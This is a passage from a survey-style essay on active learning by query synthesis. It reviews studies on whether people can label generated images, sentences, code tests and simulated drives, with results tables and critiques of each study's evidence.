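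Skipping also makes the method seem to take less work than it does, because annotators spend time on an image before rejecting it. The switch from cats and dogs to cars and horses is also a form of selection, since it replaced two categories that were hard to tell apart with two that were easy. Boundary images are likely to confuse people most when the categories are similar, which is also when a classifier needs the most help.

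### Marking where the picture changes

Annotators may find it easier to judge an unclear image when they can also see its neighbours in a sequence. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) show people a row of generated images in which, for example, a 0 gradually turns into an 8, and the annotator marks the point where the class changes.

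To build a row of images, the learner picks a real example it is uncertain about and converts it into a latent code, which requires a GAN that can also turn images into codes. The learner then draws a straight line through that code, perpendicular to its current boundary between the classes, and generates images from evenly spaced points along the line. Making the line perpendicular makes the row more likely to cross from one class to the other, and to do so abruptly.

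Each mark is an estimate of a point on the true boundary. The learner fits a flat boundary to both the marks and the ordinary labels, using two penalties. The first applies to every labelled example on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second applies when the boundary misses the marked points z, and equals the average of (w · z + b)² over those points.

A mark in a row of 17 images identifies one of the 16 gaps between them. Finding that gap by bisection would take four labels. Errors also do less harm than in Baum's algorithm, because the rows pass through different real examples, which are usually further apart than the small steps in his algorithm. The fit also averages out some of the errors.

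To see whether people could do this consistently, the researchers had ten people annotate the same 30 rows, ten from each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten 0s and 8s), SVHN (the same digits in photographs of house numbers), and a set of shoes and handbags. In a separate test, a human annotator marked ten rows that the learner chose, and the researchers compared the result with ordinary labels on single images. The accuracies below are averages over those ten queries.

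| | MNIST | SVHN | Shoes and bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows judged to show no change | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average deviation between people, in images | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Accuracy with ordinary labels | 85% | 57% | 81% |
| Accuracy with marks | 88% | 58% | 82% |

People saw no change of class in 8 of the 30 rows, including half of the shoe and bag rows. Marking the boundary improved accuracy slightly on all three datasets, but the gain was statistically significant only on MNIST. Huijser and van Gemert think ten queries were too few to show the full benefit.

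They also tested how precise the marks have to be, this time with a computer as the oracle. It marked the boundary exactly, and they then added random errors to its marks. On MNIST, exact marks gave an average accuracy of 97.3% over 150 queries, compared with 96.1% for ordinary labels. The advantage shrank as the errors grew and disappeared when their standard deviation reached four images. At five, the marks did worse than ordinary labels. The advantage also disappeared at four images on SVHN, and at five on shoes and bags.

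Huijser and van Gemert conclude that the method copes well with the disagreement they found on both sets of digits. That is right for SVHN, where people differed by only one image. On MNIST, however, people differed by about four images, the level at which the method's advantage vanished in the simulation. On shoes and bags, they differed by nearly twice as much as the method could tolerate. Oddly, the only significant gain with a human annotator was on MNIST, not SVHN, where people agreed most. The human test used too few queries to settle how much the marks help.

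The larger experiments show significant gains on all three datasets, but they provide little evidence about people because the oracle was a support vector machine trained on all the labels. It drew the same kind of flat boundary in the same latent space as the learner, so it could always give an exact answer. Marks raised average accuracy across all pairs of digits from 85.2% to 87.3% on SVHN and by less than half a percentage point on MNIST.

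A row also takes longer to annotate than a single image. Huijser and van Gemert acknowledge this and recommend the method for workers paid per task, not for a radiologist paid by the hour. Mayer and Timofte found that boundary marks did worst of the methods they compared on 5s and 7s, even though they counted a row of eleven images as one label. They add that with more than two classes, a line may cross several boundaries close together, which would make the row very hard to mark.

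### Comparing two generated images

In *Thinking Outside the Pool*, Yu and Grauman (2019) generate pairs of images for people to compare, because a pool of existing images may not contain the pairs a learner needs. Their learner ranks shoes by qualities such as comfort or sportiness, and faces by qualities such as how much they are smiling. It uses people's answers to refine its ranking.

The ranking network gives each image a score v. It estimates the probability that image i shows more of the quality than image j as

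p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(vᵢ − vⱼ))).

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. A second network, the control network, chooses the latent codes for each pair. It learns to choose pairs that the ranking network compares incorrectly, while the ranking network learns to compare them correctly. Part of each code sets how strongly the image should show each quality, and the rest covers everything else, such as pose and lighting. The control network keeps the strengths within the range of real images so that it can't cause errors by choosing absurd values.

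Five online workers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority answer. Workers rejected 17% of the pairs as illegible, so the learner has to generate about 120 pairs for every 100 that people can read. This is a good rate for images of only 64 by 64 pixels, and Yu and Grauman reasonably take it as a sign that query synthesis for images is becoming practical. But legible images can still be hard to compare. The researchers kept only comparisons on which workers largely agreed, so the 17% doesn't include pairs that people could read but not decide between.

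The main test held the number of labels constant. One learner received only real pairs, and another received half real and half generated pairs. Generated pairs improved accuracy on five of the ten shoe qualities, made no difference on two and reduced it on three. For faces, they improved accuracy on seven of the eight qualities. The average gain was about 0.9 percentage points for shoes and 2.7 for faces. The worst result was for open mouths, where accuracy fell from 87.5% to 79.2%. Yu and Grauman attribute this to the generator, which evidently drew mouths badly.

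After the learner had used every real label, adding generated pairs raised accuracy by more than 3% for shoes and 8% for faces. This was nearly twice the gain from pairs generated by a fixed rule that changed one quality at a time. So choosing pairs to suit the learner helped, at least in this task.

Yu and Grauman's next experiment casts doubt on whether the workers were needed. The code already specifies how comfortable each shoe should look, so the program can infer which of the two should look more comfortable without asking anyone. Training with these inferred answers gave slightly better results overall than training with workers' answers. The comparison favours the inferred answers, because they were added to all the real labels, while the workers' answers replaced half of them. Still, the inferred answers must have been right fairly often, or adding so many of them would have done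 harm.

### Showing the nearest real example

If people can't read a constructed image, the learner can ask about a similar real one. *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search* (2015) proposes this method, which doesn't need a generative model. The learner uses the examples already labelled to construct a point near its boundary, then finds the closest real example and asks the annotator to label it, without showing them the constructed point. According to *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, the search for the point starts from the averages of the positive and negative examples and closes in on the boundary much as bisection does.

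In experiments on several real datasets, the method ran much faster than ordinary pool-based learning and reached similar accuracy, so it reduces computing time but not the number of labels needed.

Mayer and Timofte apply the same idea to images made by a GAN. Their learner works with more than two classes, so it searches for the code whose image has the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. An image equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 has an entropy of one bit, while one equally likely to be any of the ten digits has 3.3 bits. The search therefore favours images with no clear identity, which people would find hard to label, but the person sees only the real image most similar to the generated one.

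On 5s and 7s, this method reached 98.5% accuracy with 200 labels, while random choice needed 500. It beat random choice on eight of the ten tasks that Mayer and Timofte tried, including one with nearly ten million photographs. It did no better than random choice on the task with all ten CIFAR-10 categories, which include cats, dogs, cars and horses. Some of the matches in that task were poor. For example, one generated image looked most like a horse, but its closest real matches were an aeroplane and a ship.

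The method also chooses queries faster. With 16 million images, it took 44 seconds to choose ten queries, compared with 53 minutes for scoring every image. But training the GAN and the network that compresses images for matching took nearly 27 hours beforehand, so at that scale the method saves time only after about 30 rounds.

When a real image replaces a generated one, the learner no longer gets a label for the image it constructed, and the replacement may lack the detail that mattered. In Mayer and Timofte's experiment with eyeglasses, the learner had to recognise whether a celebrity was wearing glasses, and it generated a face that it could not classify with confidence. The matching program compared whole faces, so it could return a very similar person without glasses, because few people in the collection wore them. Matching faces by the classifier's own features, which reflect the details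 it uses to classify, solved the problem, but the program had to recompute those features for the entire pool after every round.

Replacing queries with real examples also brings back the theoretical limits of choosing queries from a pool. In the earlier example of 1,000 points on a circle, the learner needed hundreds fewer labels because it started with three queries on an outer circle where there was no data. If the program replaces each of these queries with the closest point on the inner circle, all three answers will almost certainly be negative, because at most one inner point is positive. The learner must then check the points one by one.

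Replacing constructed points with the closest real examples causes a different problem for comparisons. It can change the direction from one input to the other, which is where the useful information in a pair lies. Suppose two constructed points are one unit apart on a horizontal line, and the closest real examples lie 0.4 units above one and 0.4 units below the other. The line between the real examples is tilted about 39 degrees from horizontal, so the person answers a noticeably different question. Matching the pair as a whole can reduce this error, but only if the pool contains a pair that differs in roughly the right direction.

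### Letting the generator supply the label

Diffusion models, such as the one Wei and colleagues used for their boundary digits, produce far better images than the GANs of 2017. Researchers have used them to make new training images for learners, but the label often comes from the instructions given to the model, not from a person.

*GALOT* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. To make training images of dogs, the program converts a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a list of numbers. It then adjusts these numbers, within a set distance of the original list, to maximise an acquisition function, the score a learner uses to pick its next query. Here the score measures how uncertain the classifier is about the resulting pictures. The program labels every picture "dog" without asking anyone, and the classifier learns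 from these pictures together with real ones labelled in the usual way.

As the program moves away from the original phrase, the classifier's uncertainty may rise because the picture shows an unusual dog, which is a valuable example, or because it no longer shows a dog, which makes the label wrong. The acquisition function gives both kinds of picture high scores, and only the limit on ε restricts the second kind.

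Hong and colleagues asked people to check 100 of the pictures for each combination of phrase and ε. With a well-chosen phrase and a small enough ε, up to 100% matched their labels. Accuracy fell as ε grew, most sharply when the phrase was just the name of the category. But people only had to confirm a label, which is easier than supplying one. The program also moved the numbers at random for this check. In actual use, it moves them towards pictures that confuse the classifier, so labels may become wrong at a smaller ε than they did in the check.

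The table shows how much the generated pictures contributed with and without the search. It gives average accuracies over budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 real labels, and the first row is the best of the older methods.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 81.4% | 37.1% | 27.9% |
| With generated images, no search | 82.9% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| With generated images and search | 85.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

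On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 categories, most or all of the gain came from adding pictures that people didn't have to label, and searching for informative ones added little. The search mattered more on CIFAR-10, but even there, when Hong and colleagues compared several ways of steering it, a random choice did best in the later rounds.

*Active Generation for Image Classification* (2024) also concerns training images for classifiers, while *Active Learning Inspired ControlNet Guidance for Augmenting Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2025) extends active generation to segmentation, where the label assigns each pixel to an object. Labelling every pixel by hand is slow, so labels that need no human work are especially attractive. When a generator draws a picture to fit a given map of objects, the map can serve as the label, provided that the picture follows it.

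Simulations can also replace human annotators. The medical imaging survey describes a 2021 system by Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the halfspace method) that searched a GAN's latent space for uncertain regions and generated heart scans from them. A physics-based simulation then determined how much calcium each scan showed. This made labelling up to ten times as efficient as it was with randomly generated scans. As in the yeast experiments, labelling did not depend on recognising anything.

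Wei and colleagues' work is therefore still the most informative diffusion study of what people can label, although it didn't involve an active learner.

### Do better images make the boundary clearer?

Better generators have clearly reduced one of the problems with the original digit study, and annotators who use a modern one should seldom see a meaningless blur. Workers could make sense of five in six of Yu and Grauman's image pairs, and diffusion models now produce pictures that people accept as dogs or ships nearly every time, as long as the program stays close to an ordinary description.

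Ambiguity is harder to remove, because the learner selects for it. People write shapes that lie between digits such as 4 and 9, and a generator that has learnt handwriting well will reproduce those shapes sharply. People disagreed about many of Wei and colleagues' digits even though the digits were realistic.

Even a perfect generator would have trouble with categories that have nothing in between, such as shoes and handbags. A small change in the latent code makes only a small change in a GAN's image, so any path from a code that produces a shoe to one that produces a handbag must pass through images that correspond to no real object. A better generator can shorten that stretch of the path but can't remove it. Once a classifier has learnt to separate real shoes from real handbags, its boundary must cross the path somewhere in that stretch. A learner that minimises the distance to the boundary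 will therefore ask people to label images that show neither a shoe nor a handbag.

The earlier results on digits suggested that as a learner trains, the images it is unsure about also become more like those people are unsure about. This would explain why generated queries tend to help at first and fail later. Mayer and Timofte's rerun fits this pattern, although near-copies may have contributed to the decline.

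For widely separated categories such as shoes and bags, Huijser and van Gemert suggest that the annotator could mark both edges of the gap instead of one point in the row. The edges are the last image that is certainly a shoe and the first that is certainly a bag. Both are easier to judge than the exact point of change, and any boundary between them would classify real shoes and bags correctly. With 4s and 9s, real examples fall between the two marks, and someone would still have to decide how to label them.

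## Can a learner write text or code queries that people can label?

A picture can change gradually from a 4 into a 9, but text changes at least one word at a time. No sentence lies halfway between "the film was boring" and "the film was fascinating". Averaging two sentences' features doesn't solve this, because the average may match no sentence, or match several with different labels, like the earlier pair about the man and the dog.

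A learner can write text queries by editing sentences directly, but most edits produce nonsense. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 sequences of ten words, and hardly any of them are sentences. Even a grammatical edit can change the meaning too much, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a review, whereas a picture of a 5 is still a 5 after one pixel changes.

These jumps also have an advantage, because the sentences on either side of the boundary may both be clear, like the two about the film. A text query can therefore be one word away from the opposite label and still be easy to answer, whereas a learner that closes in on the boundary between two digits produces pictures that people can't classify.

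### Swapping one word at a time

Zarecki and Markovitch made use of this by building queries from real sentences. Their program works as follows:

1. Start with a few labelled sentences (ten in the experiments) and pick one at random.
2. Mark its verbs, nouns and adjectives as replaceable, and list the ten words closest in meaning and use to each.
3. Try each swap, and discard those that change the grammatical structure.
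4. Score the remaining sentences by how uncertain the classifier is about them, move to the one with the highest score, and repeat from there.
5. Add the final sentence to the collection, where it can become the starting point for another search.

A sentence with five replaceable words has up to 50 variants that differ by one word, so a computer can score them all quickly. In each round, the program generated 20 new sentences and requested labels for the five most uncertain.

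The similar words must be chosen carefully. "Dog" and "book" are both nouns, like "cat", but only "dog" can sensibly replace "cat" in "I want to pet this cat". Some measures also rate "wine" and "drinking" as similar, although neither can replace the other in a sentence. Zarecki and Markovitch therefore used a measure that favours words that are both related in meaning and used in similar positions.

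In one example, the program turned "I thought Star Wars was really boring" into "I thought Star Wars was really fascinating". Only one word differs, so the learner can tell from the new label which word determined the old one. But mistakes can build up over several word swaps. In "Da Vinci Code sucked, as expected", the program replaced "expected" with "forecasted" and then with "preprogrammed". The result is not proper English, but an annotator could still see that the writer disliked the film.

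To check readability, the researchers showed university students 500 sentences made by word swaps, 500 real sentences and 500 that a neural network wrote on its own. Each sentence appeared twice. The students reported fully understanding 95% of the word-swap sentences, 96% of the real ones and 21% of the network's. By this measure, word swaps almost solved the problem of unrecognisable queries, at least for single sentences.

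In the main experiments, the researchers got labels from a classifier trained on all the labelled data, rather than from people. The classifier was right about 86% to 95% of the time on real sentences, depending on the dataset. To see whether it could also label invented sentences, the researchers had people label 100 of them for each of the five datasets. The classifier's accuracy on these was within two percentage points of its accuracy on real sentences.

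This check makes it unlikely that the invented sentences were much harder to label. But a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a modest difference, since chance would often shift an accuracy of 90% by three points. The check also doesn't measure how often two people disagreed or how long they took.

The queries improved the classifiers, and searching for sentences the classifier was unsure about worked better than swapping words at random. On some datasets, the invented sentences were about as useful as randomly chosen real ones. That is a good result for a learner that starts with ten sentences and has no pool of unlabeled ones, but the experiment didn't compare the invented sentences with real ones chosen by active learning.

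### Decoding sentences from a latent space

Schumann and Rehbein (2019) made that comparison in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification* and had a person label every query. Their learner wrote whole sentences with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on 1.2 million sentences from film reviews. The encoder compresses a sentence into a code of 50 numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into a sentence. During training, the encoder adds random noise to each code, so the decoder learns to produce sensible sentences from nearby codes too.

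The learner began with two labelled examples, "good movie" and "bad movie", and drew a flat boundary between positive and negative codes. It then used bisection to get close to the boundary, moved along it to a new point and decoded that point into a sentence. One version kept moving in the same direction along the boundary for several queries, and the other chose a new random direction each time.

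For comparison, the researchers also selected real sentences from the pool at random, by the classifier's uncertainty, or by taking the one nearest to each constructed point, as Wang and colleagues did with images in 2015. Schumann labelled 500 queries for each of the six methods in each of three runs. He saw them in random order, was not told which method had produced each one, and could skip any that were neutral or made no sense.

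| Source of the query | Skipped | Median time | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, random directions | 28.1% | 1.4 s | 4 words |
| Generated, one direction | 20.9% | 1.9 s | 5 words |
| Nearest real sentence, random directions | 34.2% | 4.1 s | 9 words |
| Nearest real sentence, one direction | 35.8% | 4.1 s | 10 words |
| Most uncertain real sentence | 39.0% | 4.2 s | 10 words |
| Random real sentence | 36.8% | 4.1 s | 9 words |

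The annotator skipped fewer generated sentences than real ones, although Lang and Baum's experience would suggest the opposite. Many real sentences in film reviews express no opinion, while the learner generated short judgements such as "the acting is excellent" and "a complete mess".

For the same number of queries, the generated sentences improved the classifier less than real ones. Those generated from random directions did well at first, but after about 200 queries the nearest real sentences did better and ended with the best results. Sentences generated along one direction did worst. But 500 generated queries took roughly 12 minutes to label and 500 real ones about 35, so when Schumann and Rehbein compared the methods by annotation time, the generated queries gave the more accurate classifier.

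Most of the time was saved because the generated sentences were shorter. The annotator spent about 0.35 seconds per word on generated sentences from random directions and 0.46 on random real ones, so generated text was only slightly quicker to judge per word. A pool of short real sentences might have saved nearly as much time. The annotator was not told which queries were generated, but could have guessed from their length.

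Of the labelled sentences from random directions, 59% already existed word for word in the pool. The decoder had produced these real sentences without searching the pool, which makes the queries' readability less surprising.

The decoder still produced a few text queries that, like Lang and Baum's blurs, people could not label. One consisted of "the plot is" followed by a placeholder for a word outside the decoder's vocabulary. The missing word would have shown whether the review was positive or negative, so the annotator had to skip the query. Schumann and Rehbein took the gap as a sign that the code was close to the boundary. In other sentences the placeholder did not prevent labeling, for example where it replaced the name of a film that the writer called a disappointment.

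The label also usually applied to a different point from the one the learner had chosen, because when the researchers encoded a generated sentence again, the new code was usually some distance from the original. Training on the new codes worked better than training on the originals, and the queries were still much more useful than sentences decoded from random points. But a method such as Baum's, which depends on querying exact locations, would not work with such shifts.

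### Language models as question writers

Both studies used only short sentences because the available tools handled longer text poorly. By 2023, large language models could write fluent text of almost any length, and a learner could describe the example it needed and have a model write it. The models could also ask questions that don't involve examples.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared several kinds of question. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. The topics were which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. GPT-4 asked questions in three ways:

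- It invented examples for people to label, such as an article on yoga and mental health or the address user.name@123-example.com.
- It asked yes/no questions about general preferences, such as whether the person enjoyed articles about health.
- It asked open questions, such as which online communities the person took part in and why.

Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead. For articles, where a pool of real news stories was available, some people labelled stories that the program picked from it, either at random or for variety. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method.

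The researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers and how quickly it improved during the interview. For articles and bread, all three kinds of question improved predictions significantly compared with no interview. For email addresses, only the invented examples did. Yes/no questions beat written descriptions on every topic, though not significantly for bread. For articles, the generated questions also worked better than having people label real news stories, and the open questions did especially well.

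No single kind of question worked best for every task, which makes sense given what each can reveal. With thousands of possible articles, a learner can learn more about someone's interests from a list of their hobbies than from their rejection of one article about yoga. But rules for email addresses depend on small details that people may not think of until they see an example. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

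Participants rated the task's mental demand from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews less demanding than writing a description, particularly when they labelled examples or answered yes/no questions. So people did not find the invented examples hard to label in this study, but the questions they found easiest were also the most limited in form.

Participants could answer at any length, which helped when an example was unclear. In one interview, GPT-4 described somebody who takes bread from a large company to feed their family. The participant replied that taking it to feed a family would be acceptable but taking it to get back at the company would not. A plain "yes" would have hidden that distinction, and a participant limited to one label might have seemed inconsistent on the next example.

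However, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about edge cases that were informative but easy to answer. The program didn't calculate which examples it was least certain about, so it had no built-in tendency to pick the cases people find hardest. The study therefore shows that people can label examples written to be easy to answer, but it is weaker evidence about examples chosen by an acquisition function. The questions were also about personal preferences, so each participant was the authority on the right answer, unlike an annotator who labels tumours or fraud.

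### Who answers the questions now

Once a language model can write an example, it can usually label it too. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys active learning with language models and compares 16 methods in a table. At least eight rely on people for the labels, at least five on a language model, and two on both. It is not always clear who does the labelling. The table lists APE as labelled by a model, but according to the text, APE sends the prompts it writes to human annotators.

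Most of these methods choose from existing text, but a few generate new examples. APE writes new queries for people to label, while two others generate both the examples and the labels, then discard pairs that fail a quality check. People are still the more common annotators across all the methods compared, but that doesn't mean they often label generated examples.

The main reason for using models to label is cost. In the mixed methods, a model labels most examples and people label the doubtful ones. This saves human time but leaves people with the hardest examples. Xia and colleagues warn that when one language model labels text written by another, the labels can reinforce any bias the two share and make the learner look more accurate than it is. The same danger arises when systems help to judge their own answers.

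Practitioners are more sceptical of machine-generated text than this research might suggest. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language processing, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 138 who had run short of labelled data, only 30% agreed that generating training data was a viable solution for their own tasks, while 80% thought many problems would still require supervised learning.

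The respondents also described 33 active learning projects with human annotators since 2020. Most of them chose the examples that the model was least certain about. Users of active learning named hard cases most often as an obstacle, ahead of coordinating several annotators. Difficult queries are therefore still a practical problem, even when learners show people ordinary text.

Romberg and colleagues recruited many respondents by contacting people who had published on active learning, so their survey probably overstates how common the method is. Both surveys show that people and models now act as oracles, but neither counts labels, so they don't show what share comes from each.

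### Asking what a program should do

Queries about code can also be made readable, because a person can judge what a program does without reading it. If a language model has written several programs for the same request, the learner can look for an input on which their outputs differ and ask a person which output is right. The answer rules out every program that produced a different output. This works like query by committee, with the candidate programs as the committee.

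Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested this with SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. One request asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty program listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. Even an expert might miss the mistake in the code. The system could expose it with a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty program returns "Alice", but anyone can see that neither Alice has both pets.

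The system, called APEL, finds such databases in several steps:

1. It has Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, produce many candidate programs, groups those that behave alike, and keeps the 16 most common groups.
2. It fills large databases with random records and keeps the one that is expected to reveal most about which candidate is right.
3. It removes records a few at a time, trying to keep the database informative, until at most 30 remain.
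4. It shows a person the request, the small database and up to six possible outputs, with "none of the above" as a further choice.
5. It raises the probability of the programs that agree with the answer, lowers that of the others, and asks up to two more questions if it is still unsure.

The third step makes the query manageable for people. The test problems' sample databases contained an average of 33,295 records, while APEL's questions used about ten records in total for each request. In a simulation with an annotator who never made mistakes, 91% of the chosen programs were correct with the small databases, compared with 86% with the sample databases. This was partly because the system could ask several questions.

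Small databases could still be confusing. The search sometimes produced unnatural inputs, as Lang and Baum's algorithm did, and the researchers had to add rules to avoid the typical ones. Such rules are fairly easy to write for a table of students and pets, but nobody can list what makes a grid of pixels look like handwriting.

Eleven people who weren't programmers then used APEL on 240 requests. APEL selected the right program for 75% of them, the same accuracy as the database experts' original labels and higher than the 59% for Codex's first choice. Two of the researchers had used APEL to correct the experts' labels, so the standard of comparison may somewhat favour the method, although the lead contact for the original dataset endorsed the corrections.

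Like the earlier method for finding the tilt of a boundary, Zhong and colleagues' method adjusts the probabilities of programs instead of eliminating them, so later answers can undo a mistake. But no answer can help if the right program isn't among the candidates.

### The TiCoder study

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to programming with a system called TiCoder. A language model writes both candidate programs and tests. Each test pairs an input with the output expected from a correct program. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or undefined, meaning that the program isn't supposed to handle that input. TiCoder then removes the candidates that contradict the user's answer.

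A good test divides the candidate programs evenly, so that either answer removes many of them. TiCoder groups the programs by whether they pass or fail a test, then scores the test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. If six of ten programs pass and four fail, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. A test that all ten pass scores 0, because the answer would not distinguish between them.

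In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), a user asks for the elements that two lists have in common. One list contains 1, 2, 2 and the other 2, 2, 3. The user rejects a test that proposes 2, 2 as the output, which tells the system to list each shared element only once. The input is easy to read, and the candidates give different outputs for it because the request was unclear. The user may not have thought about duplicates before, but can decide immediately how to handle them.

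To test whether such questions help, Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three short tasks. For each task, a language model had produced four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to pick the correct program or say there was none. They used a different assistant for each task. The first showed all five programs. The second asked whether two tests were right, then showed only the programs consistent with the answers. The third also filtered the programs this way, but had participants fill in the tests' expected outputs instead.

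| | All programs shown | Judge the tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

Judging tests roughly doubled the rate of correct answers, a statistically significant improvement. Supplying outputs also improved the rate, but not significantly. Both versions significantly reduced participants' reported mental load. Answering the questions was extra work, but it did not noticeably slow people down, since the differences in time could have been due to chance.

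These results are encouraging, but the study was small. The researchers fixed the programs and tests in advance and made sure that each test would remove at least one faulty program, which a real system can't guarantee. *Intent Formalization* describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 were academics. GPT-3.5 wrote the faulty programs, and current models may make mistakes that are harder to expose with two simple tests.

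The form of a question can strongly affect people's answers. In one test, the task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from the sorted list 1, 2, 4, 6. The right answer is 0. All the participants who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but when participants had to supply the output themselves, half wrote 3.

So people may have recognised the right answer when they saw it, or they may have just accepted what the system proposed. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had proposed it. On another task, all the participants rejected a wrong output, so they weren't accepting everything. But that mistake was obvious, since the task required lowercase letters and the input began with a capital.

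The risk is substantial because language models often write incorrect tests. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, reports that the first test the system proposed matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the problems in one collection and 73% in another. A user who accepted every first test would have made a mistake on more than a quarter of the problems in either collection. Models have improved since then, but users still have to notice the remaining errors.

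A wrong answer also does more damage in TiCoder than in APEL, because TiCoder removes every program that contradicts it, including all the correct ones. In large simulations with a user who never made mistakes, one question raised GPT-4's success rate on a standard set of problems from 67% to 82%, and four more raised it only to 84%. If real users were wrong 5% of the time, independently on each question, the four extra answers would eliminate the correct programs in nearly one case in five, so it would be better to stop after the first question.

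The simulated user could also answer questions that most people could not. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a test whose answer is the hundredth prime number. Everyone can read the question, and it has one correct answer, but few people could give it without a computer. The researchers therefore consider it essential to let users skip a test.

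## Can people judge behaviour that a learner has imagined?

Asking people about a program's output puts nobody at risk, but asking how a car or robot should behave can, because the machine normally has to carry out the behaviour before anyone can judge it. A learner with a simulator can generate the behaviour there instead and show people a video, so that they can judge a crash, for example, without a real one taking place.

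### Turning judgements into behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines how much reward each situation or action brings. This function is easy to write for a board game, but few people could write one for good driving.

Reward learning relies on people's judgements instead. People watch examples of behaviour and either label them or say which of two they prefer. Researchers fit a reward model to these judgements to predict how people would score behaviour they haven't seen. The agent then uses learning or planning to maximise the predicted score. Developers train language models on human feedback in much the same way, as the next section describes.

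An agent that learns only from its own experience must do something dangerous before anyone can object. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. If people judge imagined behaviour instead, the agent can learn this without the accident, and it can also ask about situations that seldom arise by chance.

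### Comparing two imagined drives

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a learner construct pairs of short drives in a simulator, then asked people which drive in each pair they preferred. They explain that they chose comparisons because people often find it difficult to demonstrate what they want, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, or to rate a drive with a number.

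Each drive is a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions. Its reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars, and the learner has to find the weights. The learner starts with many possible sets of weights, and each answer makes some of them less likely. The method, called volume removal, constructs the pair of drives for which the person's answer should eliminate as many of these sets as possible. On a driving task, it found the desired reward faster than methods that chose queries at random or didn't construct their own.

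Searching for the best pair can be slow, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) proposes generating several questions at once, and tests the idea on driving and on tossing a ball at a target. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) explains that the questions in a batch must differ from one another, or most of the answers will be redundant. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) compares synthesising pairs and choosing them from a pool with random sampling, and finds that either method can beat it.

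These simulators follow known physical rules, so people can recognise the car and the road. The main difficulty is that the two drives may look equally good.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that volume removal can favour such ties. It gives the highest possible score to any pair for which the learner assigns equal probability to both answers. Two identical drives meet this condition, although the answer would reveal nothing. The method works in practice because the search often stops at another pair before it finds an identical one.

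Their alternative is to choose the query with the highest value of

H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the goal).

H measures uncertainty in bits, as in the earlier calculation of the information in an unreliable answer. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's goal, averaged over all the goals it considers possible. The difference is the information the learner expects to gain.

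Suppose a learner is considering two questions. In the first, the drives are equally good whatever the person's goal is. The learner can't predict the answer, so the first term is one bit. Knowing the goal wouldn't help, so the second term is also one bit and the score is zero. In the second question, one driver overtakes and the other hangs back. Half of the possible goals clearly favour overtaking and the other half hanging back. The first term is again one bit, but anyone with a definite goal could answer immediately, so the second term is close to zero and the score is close to one. Volume removal would rate the two questions equally.

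Bıyık and colleagues also describe a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Suppose that every ideal speed is equally likely and that reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from the ideal. Suppose also that people's choices follow the formula Yu and Grauman used for ranking shoes, so they usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the difference is small.

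| Speeds offered | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the goal were known | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 2 or 8 | 1 bit | 0.24 bits | 0.76 bits |

The last two questions both ask whether the person's ideal speed is below or above 5. Hardly anyone could tell 4.9 from 5.1, but only people whose ideal is close to 5 would hesitate between 2 and 8. A comparison can therefore test a cut-off without showing anything close to it, whereas a learner that asks for labels on single images has to show the borderline image itself.

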